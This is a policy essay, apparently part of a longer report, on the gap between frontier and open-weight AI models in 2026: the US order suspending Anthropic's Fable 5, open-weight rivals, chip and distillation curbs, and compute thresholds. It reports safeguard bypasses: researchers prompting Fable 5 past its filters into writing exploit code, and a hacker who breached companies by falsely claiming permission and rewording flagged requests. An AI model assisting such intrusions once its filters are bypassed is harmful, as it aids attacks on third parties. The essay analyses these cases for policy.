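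The S&P 500 fell by 1.5% around the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the same drop as after R1, but different companies lost the most. Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6%, while those of two of Moonshot's Chinese rivals, Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga argues that the launch mattered because it added another good supplier, which most threatened companies that sold similar products and had no large business around them. Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, since running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with it and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

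Taboga doesn't claim that either model caused all of these losses. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and in July investors were also reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and revaluing chip companies generally. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a month later, so its technical position had not collapsed. Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

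Headlines about Mythos Preview went wrong in a similar way. After AISLE's tests in April, The Decoder announced in a headline that the "myth" of Mythos was crumbling as small open models hunted the same bugs. Its article cited two studies as evidence about small, openly available models, but one of them, Vidoc's, had tested only large closed ones. The headline also left out the false alarms on corrected code and the possibility that Mythos was still better at building exploits, both of which the article mentioned further down.

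In June, Axios reported that GLM-5.2 had "rocked the internet" by matching the agentic abilities of systems like Claude Opus 4.8. In CAISI's hacking tests, though, it performed only about as well as the older Opus 4.6.

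## The US restriction of June 2026 and other policies built on the gap

GLM-5.2 became famous partly because of when Z.ai launched it, on 13 June 2026. The day before, the US government had ordered Anthropic to keep its two best models from foreigners, and Anthropic had switched them off for everyone. Nobody had used export controls against particular AI models before. Governments and companies have since tried several other measures to make good use of the gap between the best models and the ones anyone can use, or to widen it.

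### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and news reports from the time give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order invites developers to show the government their new frontier models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to keep both from foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables them |
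| 13 June | Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 to its coding subscribers |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its filters. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on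 top AI models*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security problem.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

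Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it require a licence when an item might reach a hostile country's military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, doubts that these powers cover everything in the order. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

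Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so Americans lost the models too. Its older models stayed available, but The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their software for tools that called Fable 5 automatically. The order also hurt some of the people it was supposed to protect. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), losing the models weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to reverse the order.

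### Was the bypass dangerous?

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, attackers who lost access to Fable 5 could immediately get the same capabilities from other models.

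Officials could still have had reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the model best at writing exploits that Anthropic had released. A bypass that reaches something harmless might be close to one that reaches something dangerous. Anthropic answers that it deliberately blocks a wide margin of requests that are probably innocent, and that Amazon's technique only got responses to requests within this margin. Testers had not found a universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

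Anthropic has since proposed grading a bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily others could learn the technique. Anthropic says Amazon's technique added nothing to what existing tools could do. No such standard existed in June to guide the company's report or the government's action.

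The department lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI examined the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both the old and new versions extremely strong. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to tell the government about malicious use and to work with it on rules for future releases. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back.

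The order led to a better filter and some promises, but it's hard to argue that it closed off a dangerous ability. It also left developers unsure what would trigger another order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release only days before the order. Lawfare argued that a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority was unlikely to make anyone reliably safer, and that it didn't address what companies do with models internally.

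### What GLM-5.2 could replace

GLM-5.2 was a good substitute for some of what customers had lost. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Nathan Lambert called it the first open-weight model that felt right as a general coding agent. He had been waiting for an open-weight model to match Claude Opus 4.5 in this kind of work, which took 204 days. Lambert called the ban "a severe economic dagger" because it gave Z.ai time to win customers while the best American model was unavailable, but he gave no figures for how many switched.

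GLM-5.2 had mixed results against Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 34.3% on a test of fine-tuning other models, ahead of Fable 5 at 30.7%. On a test of writing business documents, Fable 5 was rated 1,587, far ahead of GLM-5.2 at 1,266. A programmer could replace Fable 5 fairly well that month, but GLM-5.2 was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, so a security team that lost Mythos 5 could not download anything similar.

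### The case for restricting the strongest models

The June order was a clumsy example of a policy that has a reasonable argument behind it. The argument needs three premises:

1. Models without safeguards trail the best ones by long enough for defenders to do something useful.
2. Defenders who get the best models early use that time.
3. The restriction keeps attackers from the ability until the followers catch up.

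Whether the lag is long enough depends on who is preparing. Project Glasswing's launch partners had about five months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 made similar exploit writing available to anyone. That is plenty of time for browsers, since Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in the first month and browsers can update themselves within a week or two. It is too little for much of the software underneath them. By early November, volunteers and other maintainers were known to have fixed only about 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Five months is also far too short to protect routers that nobody updates.

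Firms in Project Glasswing disclosed about twice as many flaws as comparable trends would predict, which is fairly good evidence that defenders use early access. This supports restricting a model to defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It counts against the June order, which took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks in the United States and longer elsewhere, so they could not use it to prepare during that time.

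The third premise is the weakest. The order applied to only one company, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, but the government had no such influence over Z.ai or Moonshot. Lambert adds that unauthorised people regularly gain access to closed models, including Mythos Preview.

Filters on public models are a weak barrier to routine hacking. Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he reworded the requests that were flagged. Fable 5's filters are much stricter, but no filter can verify that a user has permission. Checking users'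 identities before granting access, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do for their security models, addresses this problem more directly.

### Helen Toner's case for adaptation

In 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made the best-known case against relying on restriction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists and criminals by tracking chips, securing weights and building in safeguards.

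She accepts that advanced AI could help such people cause a catastrophe. Her objection rests on the access effect, which makes a given ability cheaper to match every year. Regulators can enforce a policy aimed at the frontier by watching a few enormous data centres, but to control a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, they have to watch more people every year.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up examining anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that real nuclear controls have been hugely expensive but are at least partly enforceable, because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

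Toner would instead treat the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", which starts when people can clearly foresee the ability and ends when it becomes widely available. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back the strongest models for a while, which she supports, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting what is coming. During the buffer, governments could pay for new defensive tools, plan for recovery after an attack and help power and water companies improve their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given amount of diffusion.

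This fits the events of 2026 better than a plan for permanent restriction does. But Toner listed several ways it could fail, including that new techniques might suddenly make models that had already spread much better at hacking. In the summer of 2026 someone published a free harness that did roughly this, and by autumn attackers were using it widely. Holding back new models does not stop old ones from improving in this way.

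A harder problem is that defenders may not use the time. The autumn attacks exploited default passwords and badly configured systems, which security agencies have warned about for decades. Another six months would help organisations that lack time, but the victims of these attacks seem to have lacked money, staff or interest. Toner's plan therefore depends on governments paying for routine security work as well as on delay.

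Toner does not apply her argument to the danger of AI systems escaping human control, where she doubts that people can adapt by trial and error. She also does not think the argument works if progress is so fast that several new dangers arrive at once.

### Did open-weight models make the dispute moot?

In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Uren (2026) went further than Toner in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk. The International Center for Law and Economics similarly argues for making systems harder to attack, and warns that too much emphasis on nonproliferation would weaken American companies.

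Uren's evidence is strongest for what he calls workaday hacking. He thinks the man in Addis Ababa could have done the same with Qwen 3.6, which can run on a home computer. Nobody tested this, but the autumn attacks, many of which used cheap DeepSeek models, suggest he was about right.

The dispute over Mythos was about a different skill. Uren himself cites a test in which the open-weight Kimi K2.5 was worse than closed models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In June, no downloadable model was known to build complete exploits as Mythos Preview did. GLM-5.3 arrived two months later, so his headline was premature when he wrote it but much closer to the truth by September. If there are only about five months to prepare, those two months matter because defenders can still use them.

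A model as capable as Mythos 5 that runs on a desktop computer is also still some way off. GLM-5.3 is well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits, and even a heavily compressed copy needs 217 GB of memory, according to KIberblick. Attackers can rent GLM-5.3 instead of running it on their own hardware, and that is enough for most purposes.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Since 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese developers got around the limits partly by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for overseas data centres that supply Chinese developers with large amounts of advanced computing power. Some existing suppliers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will judge requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese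 SI models* (2026).

The rule mainly slows the initial training of large new models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing unnamed sources, that if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects its major releases to come a year or more apart instead of six months. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release could now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

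Suppose Moonshot's models are always two months behind when they come out, and the rule lengthens the time between releases from six months to a year. With six months between releases, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next model arrives, an average of five. With a year between releases, it grows from two months to 14, an average of eight. The rule would then add about three months to the average lag. Other developers' releases would reduce this increase, while a shortage of chips could add to it by leaving each new model further behind.

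Moonshot and Alibaba would suffer most because they depend heavily on foreign data centres, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its chips, and Triolo thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether those chips can handle long training runs. The restriction is also hurting data-centre owners elsewhere in Asia, who now have idle computing power, according to Tom's Hardware.

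American policy has not been consistent. Baker McKenzie explains that in January 2026 the same department relaxed its rules on selling some chips directly to China, including Nvidia's H200. It had presumed it would refuse such sales, but it switched to reviewing them case by case.

The chip rule doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded. It is also badly suited to preventing improvements like GLM-5.3's, because Z.ai achieved that one through post-training alone. In late November the company released GLM-5.4, again built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it perform like a model three or four times its size.

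### Action against distillation

Developers of closed models have also tried to stop Chinese companies from training on those models' outputs. By February Anthropic had counted 16 million suspicious exchanges with Claude, and by September nearly 200 million, though better detection may explain some of the rise.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these efforts would have a quicker effect than the chip rule, because they interfere with post-training and therefore with the smaller updates between flagship models. One of Reuters' sources said better safeguards had partly caused GLM-5.5's delay. There is no separate estimate of these efforts' effect in months, and one would be difficult to make while the same companies are losing their chips.

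The burden falls on honest customers as well as the accused companies, because hiding a model's reasoning to prevent copying also stops customers from checking it. More than 270 companies and organisations have asked lawmakers not to confuse theft with ordinary distillation, which many of them use. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's complaint hard to reconcile with the AI industry's own record, since developers have been sued for training on allegedly pirated books.

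### China's export list and Z.ai's two-week delay

China drafted its own controls in October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies and would restrict the overseas deployment of some models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Foreigners normally get Chinese models through open releases or online access, so the draft would barely slow the spread of hacking ability. It would mostly burden Chinese companies that want to install unpublished models for customers abroad.

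Z.ai did more to slow the release of a particular model, GLM-5.3, but only by two weeks. It introduced the model on 14 August and held back the weights until 28 August, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that the company needed to strengthen the safeguards first. Z.ai reports that it has used the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real projects, so it could have warned some developers before others had the same tool.

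Two weeks is less than the 19 days that a typical Firefox fix in Anthropic's study took to reach users. Testers also saw little effect from the extra work on safeguards, because GLM-5.3 did not refuse to attack in Irregular's scenarios. The licence requires some large companies that host the model to pass a security review by Z.ai, according to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*. This requirement might make it slightly harder for a criminal to rent the model, but someone who runs a private copy can ignore it.

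### Why training-compute thresholds miss small models

Laws must define which models they cover, and the computing used for training is the easiest thing to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it for serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft, even if the weights are public.

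A common estimate of the number of calculations in a model's initial training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Using the developers' own figures:

| Model | N | D | C | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |
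| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3-Base (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |

Llama is far over the line, but DeepSeek-R1 is far under it, even though R1 was much better at mathematics and programming. R1 stays under because the reinforcement learning that turned V3-Base into R1 added only about 5%, judging by cost.

Small models have even more room under the threshold. One with 27 billion parameters could train on about 60 trillion tokens before reaching it. Distillation makes the problem worse, since a small model can inherit abilities from a large one whose training isn't counted in the small model's total. GLM-5.3 is not small, but it uses only about 40 billion parameters per token, so its initial training would have stayed under the threshold with up to about 42 trillion tokens. Post-training then more than doubled its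 ExploitBench score but would have added little to the number of calculations, which is all the threshold measures.

The same threshold covers more large models every year. If DeepSeek's quoted $5.6 million bought a third of 10²⁵ calculations, all 10²⁵ would have cost about $17 million. Computing per dollar doubles roughly every two years, so that cost would fall to about $8 million after two years and $4 million after four. A company could then exceed the threshold with a model that isn't considered advanced.

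Raising the threshold would spare those companies but exempt more of the capable models that developers had trained efficiently. Lowering it would do the opposite. As in Toner's distinction, a threshold can follow the frontier by rising over time, but to follow a fixed ability it would have to fall until it covered half the industry. The EU can change the threshold and can also designate a model below it on other grounds. Using that second power well requires testing what models can do, with training compute useful mainly for deciding which ones to test first.

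### The argument over open weights

The sharpest dispute is over whether developers should publish the weights of strong models. After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many others signed a letter of protest, and Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

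Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), first argues that open weights let a university or small business build on an advanced model without training one, and reserve expensive models for problems that need them. The savings can be large, since renting Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a quarter as much as renting Claude Fable 5.2.

Open weights also let organisations keep control of their data. Anthropic has to store Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it can look for misuse. That is a sensible precaution for such a model, but a hospital or law firm may not want anyone else to hold its files, and it can avoid this by running an open model on its own server.

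The letter warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The June order demonstrated this risk when customers around the world lost access to Fable 5 in one evening because of a dispute between one company and one government. Neither the company nor the government could have removed GLM-5.2 from a server in Toronto. Lambert fears a future in which one or two companies control models 10 or 100 times better than today's and everyone else has nothing comparable.

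Open-weight models also help researchers, who can study their internal workings, retrain them and repeat one another's experiments on the same version. Developers of closed models can change or withdraw a model during a study, and their filters can block the work, as Hugging Face found when it tried to investigate a break-in.

The signatories admit that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that wide access will help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees in the company's reply about cost, competition and control, but thinks the claim that wide access favors defenders could easily be wrong. A model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The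 claim is more plausible for software, where a company can sometimes write and distribute a fix in days, but the unfixed flaws in volunteer-run projects show that it is far from true everywhere.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, Microsoft rents out computers to run them on, and Anthropic's own models compete with them. Still, Amodei does not ask for a ban. He says stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition, but criminals would download the models anyway. The Next Web makes the same objection to the June order, arguing that a restriction removes an ability only from people who follow the rules.

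Amodei wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be international to work, and he thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

Testing would affect closed and open-weight models very differently. If a closed model fails, its developer can add a filter, limit access to approved users and fix problems after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer who wants to publish weights has to fix problems beforehand, because users can remove the safeguards. Testers would also have to consider what others could build from the model. A test of GLM-5.2 as published would have missed how well GLM-5.3, built on the same base, could write exploits, so a useful test would have to include further training and a good harness.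 Strict standards could then amount to a ban on publishing the strongest models, at least until someone finds safeguards that survive retraining.
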